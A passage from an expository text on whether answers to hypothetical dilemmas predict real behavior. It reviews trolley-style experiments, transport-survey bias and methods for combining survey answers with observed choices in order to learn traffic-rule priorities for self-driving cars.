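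A missing rule can do even more damage, as the Formula 1 test by Karagulle and colleagues shows using race results instead of people's answers. They learned how much starting position, lap times, pit stops, completed laps and the gap to the car ahead contribute to a driver's final position. They trained on three earlier races at Monza and tested on the 2025 race. With cars that dropped out included, the full formula ordered 85.3 percent of pairs correctly in both the training data and the test. Without lap times, the formula ordered 90.2 percent correctly in the training data but only 64.7 percent in the test, so choosing by training fit alone would have favored the incomplete formula.

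High confidence doesn't rule out such errors, because the software compares its candidates only with each other. In another simulation, Karagulle and colleagues left the simulated person's true weights out of the candidates. The software still stopped after an average of 13 of the 20 allowed questions in the pedestrian scenario and 11 in the overtaking scenario. In many runs it must therefore have assigned 99 percent probability to the wrong weights. The chosen weights still agreed with 88 percent of the simulated person's answers in the pedestrian scenario and 83 percent in the overtaking scenario, but the list of rules in this test was correct.

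In the study with people, the software's confidence still gave some indication of whether the weights would match the check answers. It reached 99 percent confidence in 17 of the 21 cases, and in those the weights agreed with 86 percent of the check answers. In three of the other four cases, the weights agreed with at most one of the three check answers.

Researchers can set aside some questions to test the model, drawing them at random from realistic scenes that include circumstances the model ignores. If the model predicts these answers with 95 percent confidence but is wrong a third of the time, the rule list or the description of the scenes is probably incomplete. The people who gave the unexpected answers can often explain what is missing.

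## Whether answers to dilemmas predict what people do

Learning rule priorities from people's answers to posed dilemmas depends on transfer, the degree to which those answers predict behavior in real conflicts. Testing a model on held-out questions shows only whether it predicts a person's other answers, not whether she drives the way she answers. Someone may say in fifty scenes that she would wait behind the parked van, then on a real drive cross the line after ten seconds because she is late for work. If many people are like her, a learner will get their priorities wrong however well it chooses its questions.

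Psychologists have tested transfer with electric shocks, money and donated meals. Their results seem to disagree, partly because they compare different kinds of response.

### Judgments, predictions and choices

A person can respond to the van scene in three ways.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Judgment | "A driver should wait behind the van." |
| Prediction | "I would wait behind the van." |
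| Choice | She waits, or she crosses the line. |

What a person thinks is right, what she expects to do, and what she does can all differ. A driver may consider speeding wrong, expect to speed on an empty road, and keep to the limit because her mother is in the car. Researchers who collect answers about driving mostly ask for judgments. Helou and colleagues asked which of two cars drove more reasonably, Sun and colleagues asked whether a driver's behavior was reasonable, and participants in the Moral Machine judge what a car with failed brakes should do.

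When people's judgments and choices differ, a car's purpose determines which it should learn. It has to learn their judgments if it should drive the way they think is right, even when they don't drive that way themselves. To predict other drivers, or to drive as its owner would, it has to learn their choices.

Answers can also match behavior on average without predicting what any one person does. Suppose 70 of 100 drivers say they would cross the line, and 70 of the 100 do cross. If answers and behavior are unrelated, 49 drivers say they would cross and then cross, and 9 say they would wait and then wait, so 58 answers are right. If instead 50 drivers say they would cross, and all of them do, along with 20 who said they would wait, the averages differ by 20 points but 80 answers are right. An engineer who wants one default priority order for a fleet of cars needs the averages to agree, while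 one who wants each car to follow its owner's priorities needs answers that predict what each owner does.

### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested both. First, 208 students filled in an online questionnaire with ten dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which harming one person would save several. They rated from 1 to 5 how morally appropriate it would be to sacrifice the one and, separately, to refuse. They also answered questions that measured empathy, psychopathic traits and how much they enjoy thinking hard.

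One to two weeks later, the students came to the laboratory one at a time. Fifteen didn't come and one withdrew on seeing the equipment, which left 192. Each saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The shock was fake, but the students learned this only afterward.

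Another 83 students answered the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button.

Eighty-four percent of the students who faced real mice pressed the button, while 66 percent of those who only read about the mice said they would. A gap this large would be unlikely by chance (p = .017).

Answers to the ten dilemmas predicted what the readers said they would do about the mice. Each additional point in favor of sacrifice on the five-point scale multiplied their odds of saying they would press the button by 2.14. For the students who faced real mice, the factor was only 1.35, which could easily have been due to chance (p = .41). None of the personality measures predicted the real choice either, although psychopathic traits and enjoyment of thinking both correlated with answers to the dilemmas. Students who had favored sacrifice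 in the dilemmas did, however, press the button sooner, doubt their decision less and feel less uncomfortable about it.

The comparison of averages is therefore between one group's predictions and another group's choices. The individual comparison is between people's judgments about human victims and their own choices about mice. Nobody in the study predicted their own choice and then made it, so the results don't show how well people can predict their own behavior.

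The students in the laboratory also had a 20-second limit and an experimenter in the room, and the readers presumably had neither. The time limit can't easily explain the gap, because anyone still undecided when it ran out counted as refusing, which would lower the share who pressed. The experimenter's presence might have raised or lowered that share.

The students also had doubts about the shocks. On average they were 55 percent sure that none would come, though only 12 were completely sure. Bostyn and colleagues found the same results with and without these 12, and most participants reported feeling very uncomfortable. But a driver about to pass a cyclist has no similar doubt that a collision would hurt someone.

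### What the critics got right

The experiment drew four published commentaries. *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior* (Evans and Brandt, 2019) makes the most important statistical point, which is that a significant link among the readers and a nonsignificant one among the students with real mice don't show that the two links differ. Evans and Brandt tested the difference directly, and it wasn't significant (p = .32). The experiment also had only a 46 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

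Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, concede this. They still consider the result for real choices informative by itself, because they calculate that their sample had a 97 percent chance of detecting a link as strong as the readers'. The standard error implied by the published numbers suggests that the chance was much lower, only slightly better than half. The factor of 1.35 and its z score of 0.83 (the estimate divided by its standard error, on a logarithmic scale) give a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.66 to 2.7. The interval includes 2.14, so the real choices may have depended on the questionnaire answers just as strongly as the readers' predictions did.

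The two teams also disagree about Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favor one hypothesis over another. Evans and Brandt report a factor of 3.47 in favor of no difference between the links. Bostyn and Roets report a factor of 5.11 in favor of a stronger link among the readers, which they conclude is about 1.5 times more credible than no difference. But the two factors aren't comparable. With a prior centered on zero, as in the rest of this exchange, a stronger link among the readers starts with a probability of one half, so the data can at most double that probability. The factor of 5.11 must therefore compare a stronger link with a weaker one rather than with an equal one. On a common scale, the data favor no difference over a stronger link by about two to one, which is too little to settle the question.

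Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, object to how the original analysis used the ratings. Someone who has to choose between two options compares them, so they subtract each student's rating for refusing from the rating for sacrificing. This score has a stronger link to the real choice, but the link is still of borderline significance (a factor of 1.56, p = .077). They conclude that the data support neither a link nor its absence.

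Bostyn and Roets reply that the two ratings measure separate things and vary by different amounts, and that their own analysis already included both. They are right that subtracting one rating from the other adds no information, but it leaves one number to estimate instead of two, which helps in a small sample if the two ratings matter about equally. Plunkett and Greene chose the difference score after the data were public, and Bostyn and colleagues hadn't preregistered their analysis either, so neither version deserves much confidence.

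Colman, Gold and Pulford rightly object in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (2019) that nobody asked the students whether pressing the button was right. The questionnaire differed from the task in the kind of response, the victims and the harm. A student who thinks a general may bomb a building with civilians nearby can still think it wrong to shock a mouse. Bostyn and colleagues could answer that the same questionnaire did predict what the readers said about the mice, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation. But this answer relies on a difference between the readers and the others that Evans and Brandt found was not statistically significant.

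The remaining commentary accepts the results but argues that hypothetical dilemmas are still useful. Few people ever face such a choice, but everybody judges those who do, and Bostyn and Roets agree that dilemmas can show how people make those judgments. The same applies to self-driving cars, since far more people will judge a car's decision than will ever have to make it.

The study is also limited because each student chose only once. Suppose half of a group press the button 80 percent of the time when they face this choice, and the other half press it 20 percent of the time. If everyone's answers follow the same percentages as their choices, transfer is perfect. Yet one answer would match one choice only 68 percent of the time, and the correlation between them would be 0.36. With ten answers and ten choices per person, the correlation between the averages would be 0.85. A single answer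 and a single choice can therefore be weakly correlated even when the priorities behind them are strongly linked.

Predicting individuals was also difficult because most of them did the same thing. Anyone who guessed "press" for every student would have been right 84 percent of the time. Even if the stronger link among the readers also applied to real choices, a student one point above the average on the scale would have about a 92 percent chance of pressing and a student one point below it about a 71 percent chance, so the best guess for both would still be that they press.

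The gap between the group averages remains, and Evans and Brandt also found it when they reanalyzed the data. But the claim that answers don't predict what individuals do is much weaker than it first seemed.

### Real shocks to people

Bostyn and colleagues later repeated the test with human volunteers and real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies with 794 participants in total. Each participant met three confederates of the researchers. Two of them would receive a painful shock unless the participant chose to have the third shocked instead.

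Bostyn explains in an essay about the work, *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, that the participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier. They could redirect the shock by walking up to the third person, looking them in the eye and pressing a button on that person's shoulder. The first study varied how close the participants were to the people they might harm, and the second varied the confederates' gender. Neither significantly affected what people chose.

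This time, the hypothetical answers did predict the real choices. The paper's abstract describes the prediction as moderate, while Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest". By a common convention, a correlation of 0.3 is moderate and one of 0.1 is small. If answers and choices are both evenly split, answers match choices 65 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.3 and 55 percent at 0.1, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Even 65 percent would be little use for tailoring a car to its owner from one answer. But it would contradict the mouse experiment's conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value, and this study had a sample four times as large and used human victims.

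As in the mouse experiment, the hypothetical dilemmas described different situations from the real one, such as runaway trolleys and a bombing. Questions about the shocks themselves might have predicted the choices better. The confederates, unlike the person on the trolley track, had agreed to take part, so some participants may have felt freer to shock them.

After the first choice, the participants watched the shocks and then faced the same decision again. About a third switched. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), an earlier version of the paper with 438 participants, put the share at 35 percent. Most of those who switched wanted to spread the pain fairly, so that nobody was shocked twice while someone else was spared.

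Bostyn writes that people's first decisions did not help the researchers predict their second. This is compatible with two thirds of people making the same choice twice. If about 79 percent of people choose one option each time, and the second choice doesn't depend on the first, about a third of them will switch by chance. The number of switches by itself is therefore weak evidence that the first outcome changed people's minds. The reasons participants gave are better evidence. One reported deliberately doing the opposite of what they did the first time.

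A fixed priority order cannot explain why someone chooses differently in two identical scenes. The learner would have to either treat the switch as an error or include a fairness rule that takes earlier events into account. In traffic, for example, a parked van may leave room for only one car at a time, and a driver who has just let three oncoming cars through may feel that it is her turn. If she then goes, her choice will appear inconsistent with the earlier ones in a model that uses only the current scene.

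Participants also gave reasons that don't depend on how many people get hurt. Some thought that pain is easier to bear in company, so it was worse to shock the person sitting alone. Others didn't want to be responsible and left the outcome to fate. If a driver waits behind the van only because she dislikes being the one who decides, a learner will still conclude that she ranks staying on her side of the center line above making progress.

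### Meals, money and self-interest

In the mouse experiment, more people intervened than predicted. Colman and colleagues found the opposite in an earlier experiment, where participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage lost a meal instead of five children.

| Experiment | Said they would intervene | Intervened | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks to mice | 66% | 84% | +1.0 |
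| Meals, British participants | 91% | 80% | −0.9 |
| Meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% | −1.0 |

A learner that used the predictions in a Boltzmann model would misjudge the difference in cost between the options by about 1 in each case. That error is large enough to change the clearance-first driver's 73 percent chance of crossing the line to 88 percent or 50 percent, depending on its direction.

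The order of the options is more reliable. In two of the three cases, most people chose the option that most had predicted, and the Chinese participants who faced the real decision were almost evenly split. So a learner that only needs to know which of two rules ranks higher would often be right when one that estimates weights would be wrong.

Bostyn and Roets doubt that the two experiments are comparable. The orphanage received extra meals whatever the participants did, and the children were on another continent and would eat weeks later. In their own experiment, the victims were in the same room and the threatened pain was immediate. These differences may explain why the gaps between answers and actions go in opposite directions. They also show that one can't assume the same gap in traffic.

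Researchers have suggested two reasons for such gaps. Colman and colleagues cite the "hot-cold empathy gap", the tendency of calm people to misjudge how they will act when their emotions are strong. Bostyn suggests in the Association for Psychological Science press release *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* that people answering a hypothetical question are free to pick the most socially acceptable answer. Either could be right, but both need a further assumption to predict the direction of the gap. For social acceptability to explain both experiments, it would have to look better to refuse when the victims are mice but to intervene when they are hungry children.

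In all of these experiments, the person deciding has little to gain either way, whereas drivers usually have something to gain. A driver who squeezes past a cyclist, for example, saves time while the cyclist bears most of the risk. A 2012 experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues is closer to this situation, because participants could keep money by letting another person receive shocks. According to Colman and colleagues, people said they would give up more money to spare others from mild shocks than they gave up when the shocks were real. Bostyn and colleagues similarly report that people were more willing to harm others for profit in reality than in the hypothetical version.

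If drivers treat time as FeldmanHall's participants treated money, they will overstate how long they would wait for someone else's safety. Suppose a driver says she would wait up to 60 seconds behind a cyclist rather than pass half a meter too close, but in practice she passes after 20. A learner that uses her answer will give clearance three times as much weight, relative to time, as one that uses her driving. Her driving is the better guide for a car that has to predict whether she is about to pull out, though her answer may be better for teaching a car to drive considerately.

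Dickinson's *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) gives the best evidence that answers to dilemmas can predict choices years later. He recruited 301 people who had answered six hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. In the new task, the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonus payments instead of killing people. Each person decided whether to pull the lever in 15 versions, with zero, one, three or five bonuses on each track. The earlier answers significantly predicted the new choices.

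Fifteen choices per person should make individual differences much easier to detect than one choice, and Dickinson had registered the hypothesis in advance. But the stakes were lower than the title suggests. Only one version would count, and one person from a randomly selected group would decide for the others. In the version with five bonuses on the main track and one on the side track, a participant's choice had at most a 1 in 105 chance of destroying anyone's dollar. About 80 percent of the participants also came from the top and bottom quarters of a personality scale, and including so many people with extreme scores can make people look more predictable than they are.

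As in the mouse experiment, personality predicted hypothetical choices better than consequential ones. Dickinson found that traits such as sadism and narcissism were linked to participants' answers about killing, but he didn't find that link when money was at stake. People who tend to check their first intuition more often chose to destroy the fewest bonuses, in both kinds of dilemma. Researchers who want to use personality to explain differences between drivers should therefore test whether it predicts driving, not just answers.

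### Virtual reality

Virtual reality lets people act out a dilemma without harming anybody. Neuroscience News describes two such experiments. In one, participants pushed against a robotic arm that simulated resistance. In the other, they pushed a lifelike sculpture of a person while watching the virtual scene. In both, they sacrificed one person to save others more often than their answers to a questionnaire about moral judgments would suggest.

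This result is in the same direction as that of the mouse experiment, and Bostyn and colleagues cite earlier virtual-reality studies with similar results. But the virtual-reality experiments compare judgments with simulated actions, so both the equipment and the kind of response change. A participant may push the person and still think it wrong. Isolating the effect of the equipment would require the same response in both settings, for example by having people press a key for "push" after reading the story.

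Colman and colleagues used the meals again in an experiment with an on-screen animation. Participants could intervene by clicking a switch in one version, and by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat in the other. More people judged the intervention permissible when it took only a click, but the number who intervened did not differ significantly. Even so, people who considered the intervention right were more likely to carry it out.

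The meals experiment also bears on another argument by Plunkett and Greene, who defend trolley dilemmas as tools for comparing cases, like the switch and the push, and not as substitutes for real emergencies. In that experiment, the change that appeared in the judgments didn't clearly appear in the actions, so comparisons between cases may not transfer to behavior any better than averages do. For example, if an oncoming car makes people who answer a dilemma less willing to cross the center line, a researcher may not be able to trust even the direction of that change, let alone its size, to predict what drivers do.

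Participants in virtual reality experiments also know that the person on the track isn't real, so these experiments can test the effects of vividness, movement and time pressure, but not the effects of real harm.

### Having the same people answer and drive

A driving simulator allows a more direct test. A researcher could ask people about the cyclist who swerves around a pothole, then have them drive that scene two weeks later. She should ask both what a driver should do and what they themselves would do. Suppose most say that a driver should cross the line but predict that they wouldn't, and then don't. Their predictions would be accurate, and their judgments would be a poor guide to their behavior. If she had asked only for judgments, she might have concluded that people can't predict their own behavior.

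Answers given in a simulator aren't enough to show how people would drive. Karagulle and colleagues had eleven people in a simulator compare trajectories that racing drivers had produced. The learned weights matched 79 percent of the answers used to check them, which shows only that the participants' answers were fairly consistent with each other.

Each person should also drive several versions of the conflict, because one drive, like one press of a button, is weak evidence of someone's tendencies. The researcher would have to hide the conflicts among ordinary scenes, because a driver who expects a cyclist to swerve at every pothole will slow down in advance and avoid the conflict. Some drivers will slow down early anyway, which leaves gaps in the data. If these drivers are also the ones who rank clearance highest, leaving them out makes drivers as a group look less considerate than they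 are.

The result also depends on skill. A driver who intends to leave 1.5 m may leave only 1.2 m because she misjudges the width of the car. A researcher who compares the driver's answer with the recorded gap will count this as a failure of transfer, although her priorities haven't changed. The researcher could measure such errors separately by having people drive past a cyclist on a road wide enough for them to keep both rules.

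Simulator studies can impose a real loss of time more easily than real danger. If participants can go home as soon as they finish the route, waiting behind a van makes them leave later. But nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so drivers may take risks there that they wouldn't take on a road. They may also drive more carefully than usual because they are being recorded.

### What changes behind the wheel

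**Time pressure** depends on the kind of conflict. When the cyclist swerves 12 m ahead of a car going 50 km/h, the driver has 1.35 seconds to notice, decide and act before the car closes the gap. Someone answering a question about the scene can watch the video again, so her answer may describe a choice she would have no time to make on the road. The driver behind the parked van can take as long as she likes, so there is less reason to expect answers and behavior to differ.

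Answering a dilemma and facing it have different **consequences**, even when nobody gets hurt. The respondent loses no time by saying she would wait and pays no fine for saying she would cross. On the road, delay and fines matter, as does the fear of a crash. The shock experiments involve real pain to others but no delay or danger to the person deciding, so even the real choices in them leave out much of what a driver has to weigh.

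Many questions also remove uncertainty. A driver who pulls out around the van can't be sure that the oncoming lane will stay empty, but a respondent who has watched a video of the whole maneuver knows that it did. People who approve of the maneuver after seeing it succeed may not attempt it themselves.

Habit could make answers about traffic predict behavior better or worse than answers about trolleys do. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people misjudge trolley dilemmas because they have never experienced anything like them. Most drivers have passed hundreds of parked vans and can remember what they did. But they may pass vans without thinking about it, and when a researcher asks, they may answer from the traffic rules rather than from memory. Asking "What did you do the last time this happened?" would probably help, at least for conflicts that happen often.

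Being observed affects both answers and actions, so neither can be taken as what people would say or do unobserved. The students had an experimenter behind them when they decided about the mice, whereas a driver alone in her car does not, though other drivers may honk. In the later experiment, some participants had to walk up to the person they chose to shock, while others could act from a distance. Such details can matter a lot. In Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told people to give someone increasingly strong shocks, and 65 percent are usually said to have gone all the way to 450 volts. Vives and Caspar (2025) point out in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts* that obedience changed dramatically when Milgram varied the location, the distance to the victim or the experimenter's status.

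Because these factors usually change together, an experiment that only compares a questionnaire with a real choice can't show which of them caused a difference between the two. Researchers could vary one factor at a time, for example by giving half of the respondents two seconds to answer, or by stopping the video before it shows whether the oncoming lane stays empty. If the answers change, the original ones were probably a poor guide to behavior on the road. If they don't, the factor may still matter in a real car, where it comes with fear or impatience.

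Repeating the choice in different settings would also help. *Ends versus Means* (Bénabou, Falk and Henkel, 2024) tests how consistently people put outcomes or duties first by giving them a trolley dilemma with real stakes, four other games and a rule-following task. A traffic version could ask people to choose between leaving enough clearance and staying on their side of the center line in three scenes, where they pass a cyclist, a pedestrian and a parked car with its door open. If someone chooses clearance in all three, their choice in a fourth scene is easier to predict than it would be from a single answer.

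### Ordinary traffic conflicts

None of these experiments involves a driver who can't keep two traffic rules at once, so any conclusion about traffic is an extrapolation. The experiments mostly concern harm to someone who would otherwise have been safe. In the van scene, the driver delays herself, crosses a painted line or makes a cyclist uncomfortable. People may find it easier to predict their own choices when so little is at stake, or they may care so little that their choices vary from day to day.

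The experiments do give some reason to use answers to rank rules across a population. The majority's behavior matched the majority's answer, except where the real choices were nearly even. In the videos by Helou and colleagues, 29 of 34 respondents chose to hit a vehicle rather than a pedestrian. That would probably remain the majority choice after a shift as large as those in the experiments with mice and meals. Its log-odds were about 1.8, so after a shift of 1 against it, 68 percent would still make it. A 60 to 40 split could easily reverse, since the same shift would turn it into about 36 to 64. Both calculations assume that the gap between answers and behavior is no larger in traffic than in those experiments.

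Weights deserve less trust, particularly the weight of progress, because it sets a driver's own interest against someone else's safety. That weight is also one of the easiest to check. Vans block lanes often enough that researchers can observe how long drivers wait before crossing the line, provided they also collect recordings of drivers who never crossed. They can't do this for a choice between hitting a cyclist and swerving into oncoming traffic, so people's answers are hardest to test in the dilemmas where researchers need them most.

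## Combining answers with observed behavior

Researchers who have a few recorded conflicts and many answers can combine the two. Transport economists have done this since about 1990 because they have a similar problem. They want to know how travelers weigh time against money, but the two often rise together on real trips, so it is hard to estimate each weight separately from recorded trips alone. Researchers can vary time and cost independently in a survey, so they use the answers to separate the two weights and the recorded trips to keep the estimates consistent with what people do.

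At a conference in 1989, Ben-Akiva and Morikawa presented a general way to combine data sources with different errors, such as ticket sales and passenger surveys. By 1990 they were fitting a single model to observed trips and survey answers.

### Shared weights and different noise

The same difficulty occurs in the van scene. Swinging wide gives the cyclist a meter more room than passing close, but takes the car a meter further over the line. Suppose 73 percent of the drivers who pass swing wide. In the Boltzmann model, the log-odds of swinging wide are then 1.0, so a meter of clearance weighs 1 more than a meter over the line. The weights could be 2 and 1, or 6 and 5, and more recordings of this scene would fit both pairs equally well.

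Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, use one choice model for each source. For two options A and B, let d₁, d₂ and so on be the amounts by which B violates each rule more than A does. In the terms used here, the models are:

| Source | Log-odds of choosing A |
|---|---|
| Observed choices | w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + a |
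| Survey answers | μ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + b) |

The weights w are the same in both models. The constants a and b cover anything else that favors A in one setting, such as a habit on the road or a more natural-looking video in the survey. The scale factor μ is above 1 if people answer more predictably than they act, and below 1 if less. Anything the model leaves out counts as noise, so if it omits oncoming traffic, drivers who react to that traffic will seem erratic.

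Suppose the answers fit weights of 4 for clearance and 2 for side, and both constants are zero. Weights of 2 and 1 with μ = 2 would produce the same answers, so the survey alone can't separate the weights from the scale. But the recorded choices require weights that differ by 1, and only μ = 2 gives that difference, so the combined weights are 2 and 1.

The answers alone give log-odds of 4 − 2 = 2.0 for swinging wide, or a probability of 88 percent. Behavior has a relative scale of 1/μ = 0.5, which reduces the log-odds to 1.0, or 73 percent. Halving every weight lowers confidence in the ranking without changing it, so a car that uses the weights to choose its own path does the same thing either way. But a car that has to predict other drivers should put the share who pass the cyclist too closely at 27 percent, not 12 percent.

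Software estimates the weights, constants and scale together by finding the values that maximize the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the observed choices and the answers. With 3,000 answers and 30 recorded conflicts, the answers will largely determine the ratios between the weights, and the conflicts will mostly set the scale and the constants for behavior. If the answers give the wrong ratios, 30 conflicts will hardly correct them.

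### Testing whether the weights are shared

To test whether the weights are shared, one can also fit each model separately, with its own weights. Together, the two separate fits are always at least as good as the joint fit, because they have more free parameters. If the weights are shared, twice the difference in total log-likelihood should usually be small. Statisticians compare this value with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of shared weights minus one, because the joint fit also estimates a scale factor.

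The van example can't be tested this way because it has only one observed trade-off, and the scale can always be chosen to fit it. A test needs at least two different trade-offs that occur in both sources.

Morikawa and colleagues applied the method to a Japanese rail corridor. Only four of the 26 daily trains had high-grade cars, and the operator wanted to know how many travelers would switch to rail if more trains had them. Passengers reported their actual trip and ranked train, bus and car under hypothetical conditions, such as 13 high-grade trains a day. The models used 255 observed choices and 434 answers.

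| Model fitted to | Value of an hour's travel time on business |
|---|---|
| Observed choices | about 1,500 yen |
| Survey answers | about 400 yen |
| Both | about 560 yen |

The scale factor can't explain the nearly fourfold gap between observed choices and answers, because it multiplies the weights of time and money equally and so cancels when one is divided by the other. The weight of the time business travelers spent getting to and from the station or bus terminal also changed sign between observed choices and answers. Their answers alone would suggest that they prefer to spend longer getting there. Both differences could be due to chance, since the estimates of these weights are very imprecise.

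Morikawa and colleagues don't test whether the weights are shared, but we can do so from their published log-likelihoods, which are −149.25 for the observed choices, −271.18 for the answers and −427.59 for the joint model. Twice the difference between the joint model and the sum of the other two is 14.3. With four shared weights, a value above 7.8 would be unlikely by chance, so the result counts against shared weights. The calculation somewhat overstates this evidence because it treats the answers as independent, although many passengers answered several questions.

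The joint model puts rail's share of trips at 73.5 percent, close to the actual 73.6 percent. Fitting the constants to the observed choices guarantees this match, so it doesn't validate the weights. The model's more interesting forecast is that additional high-grade trains would raise rail's share by 3.9 points. The weight of high-grade trains comes entirely from the answers, converted to behavior with a scale estimated from other trade-offs. Only ridership after the upgrade could show whether the conversion was right.

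### What a scale factor can't fix

A positive scale factor can move a prediction toward or away from 50 percent, but never across it. Suppose 88 percent of respondents say they would swing wide, but only 27 percent of drivers do. A relative scale of 0.5 changes the prediction from 88 to 73 percent, and a scale of 0.1 changes it to 55 percent. No positive scale can bring it down to 27 percent, because the drivers rank the two rules in the opposite order from the respondents.

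A single scale also fails when the size of the gap between answers and behavior depends on the rules involved. Suppose the answers give log-odds of 2.0 in favor of clearance, both against side and against progress. On the road, the log-odds are 1.0 against side but only 0.2 against progress, because drivers are in more of a hurry than they admit. The two trade-offs need scales of 0.5 and 0.1. A single scale of 0.3 predicts that 65 percent of drivers will protect the cyclist in either case, but the true figures are 73 and 55 percent.

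The scale can be estimated only from trade-offs that occur in both the answers and the observed behavior. For traffic rules, these are mostly mild and common, like passing a parked van. The predictions depend heavily on the assumption that the same scale applies to severe, rare conflicts. For example, respondents in the study by Helou and colleagues preferred hitting a vehicle to hitting a pedestrian, with log-odds of 1.8.

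| Relative scale of behavior in severe conflicts | Predicted share who hit the vehicle |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (panic makes drivers erratic) | 59% |
| 0.5 (the same as for parked vans) | 71% |
| 1.5 (nearly everyone avoids the pedestrian) | 93% |

The recordings of parked vans fit all three rows equally well. A severe conflict may also change the weights, for example if fear makes drivers protect their own car, and then even the majority choice could be different.

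### Swiss citizenship votes

Unlike the mouse experiment, *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey answers with real votes on nearly the same decision. Until 2003, voters in some Swiss municipalities decided by secret ballot whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Before each vote, they received a leaflet describing the applicant's age, sex, education, origin and integration. In the votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. Most other attributes made little difference.

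In 2014, the researchers recruited 1,979 citizens from these municipalities and asked them to decide on invented applicants. They analyzed the answers of those who said they had taken part in the real votes. Each respondent saw one of five survey designs. Students and staff of a university in Zurich later completed one of the designs.

| Survey design | Average error, 21 effects | Largest error | Correlation with real votes |
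|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 points | 9 points | 0.44 |
| Two in a table, must pick one | 4 points | 21 points | 0.34 |
| Two described in text | 3 points | 15 points | 0.29 |
| One in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 0.29 |
| One described in text | 4 points | 17 points | 0.26 |
| Two in a table, must pick one (students and staff) | 7 points | 28 points | 0.13 |

A model fitted to the votes reached a correlation of only 0.58, so 0.44 is a good result. The small average error is less impressive, because most of the true effects were close to zero. The best design also almost exactly reproduced the large penalty for Turkish and Yugoslavian applicants, which matters more than the average error because respondents had reason to hide that penalty.

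The design most like the official leaflet, with one applicant described in text, missed this penalty almost entirely. Seventy-two percent of its respondents accepted every applicant, compared with 56 percent of those who saw two applicants in a table. Hainmueller and colleagues think that comparing two applicants made people pay more attention. This is encouraging for driving studies that show pairs of videos, but such studies usually make people pick one, and in the Swiss survey forcing a choice greatly exaggerated the advantage of being born in Switzerland. The students' poor results suggest that who answers also matters, so if drivers in Boston provide the recordings, students elsewhere may be a poor source of answers.

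Even the best design predicted that voters would reject only 21 percent of applicants, when they actually rejected 37 percent, a difference of 0.8 in log-odds. The constants in the joint model can correct such a gap if data on some real choices are available. A survey about parked vans might similarly show what makes drivers more willing to cross the line but be wrong about how many cross.

The study doesn't show whether answers predict individual behavior, because nobody can match a secret ballot to a respondent. Like the students with the mice, the voters had little to gain or lose personally from most decisions.

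### Hypothetical bias in transport surveys

People's answers are less reliable when they have something to lose. In their two-part review, *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) define hypothetical bias as a deviation that arises because people choose in a hypothetical setting instead of a more realistic one. Of the 14 transport studies they found, 12 reported significant bias. The other two studied the routes pedestrians take in an evacuation, and both were by the same two researchers, one of whom is the review's lead author. In health, seven of ten studies found little or no bias, perhaps because patients and doctors take questions about treatment more seriously.

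Most transport studies comparing surveys with real choices have found that people value their time less in surveys. In a laboratory experiment by Krčál and colleagues, participants faced the same choices with real or imagined waiting, and they valued their time 70 percent as much when the waiting was imagined. If the same discount applied behind the van, a driver who says she would wait up to 60 seconds before passing the cyclist too closely would wait only 42. The experiment traded time against money, so the discount could be different when the alternative is endangering someone. Some studies, including an Australian one on public transport, have found the opposite bias.

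Many studies across the four fields in the review found that surveys exaggerate how many people would pay for something at all, but don't distort how people trade one feature against another once researchers correct for scale. The Swiss results are similar. However, transport surveys often misestimate the value of time, which is also a trade-off between two features. Researchers should therefore let the weight of progress differ between the two models if they have enough recordings to estimate it separately.

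In the second part of the review, Haghani and colleagues report that models fitted to both answers and observed behavior often predict better than models fitted to answers alone. They also describe a way to bring the questions closer to behavior. Researchers start with a choice someone really made and ask whether the person would still make it if the chosen option were worse or an alternative were better. Chiu and Guevara (2019) tried this with commuters. Ordinary survey questions underestimated the value of time, while the adapted questions gave a value statistically indistinguishable from the one estimated from real choices. Models fitted to answers to the adapted questions also predicted held-out real choices better than models fitted to answers to the ordinary ones.

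A researcher could show a driver a recording of her car waiting eight seconds behind a van, and ask what she would have done if the van had stayed for 40. Questions like this extend one recorded conflict to several similar ones that didn't occur. But the driver may remember something the recording doesn't show, such as a motorcycle in the oncoming lane, and take it into account in every answer. She may also want to appear consistent with what she did. It would therefore be a mistake to model her answers as independent of her original choice.

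Survey answers can also reveal what drivers wanted to do when traffic prevented it. *Modelling lane changing behaviour in approaches to roadworks* (Hess, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) combines driving-simulator data with survey choices. A driver approaching a lane closure picks a target lane and then looks for a gap. She may never find one, and the recording shows only the lane she ended up in. A driver who stays behind the van may rank staying on her side of the road above making progress, or she may have wanted to cross but found the oncoming lane full. A model of her choice should include only the options that were open to her.

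### Starting from demonstrations

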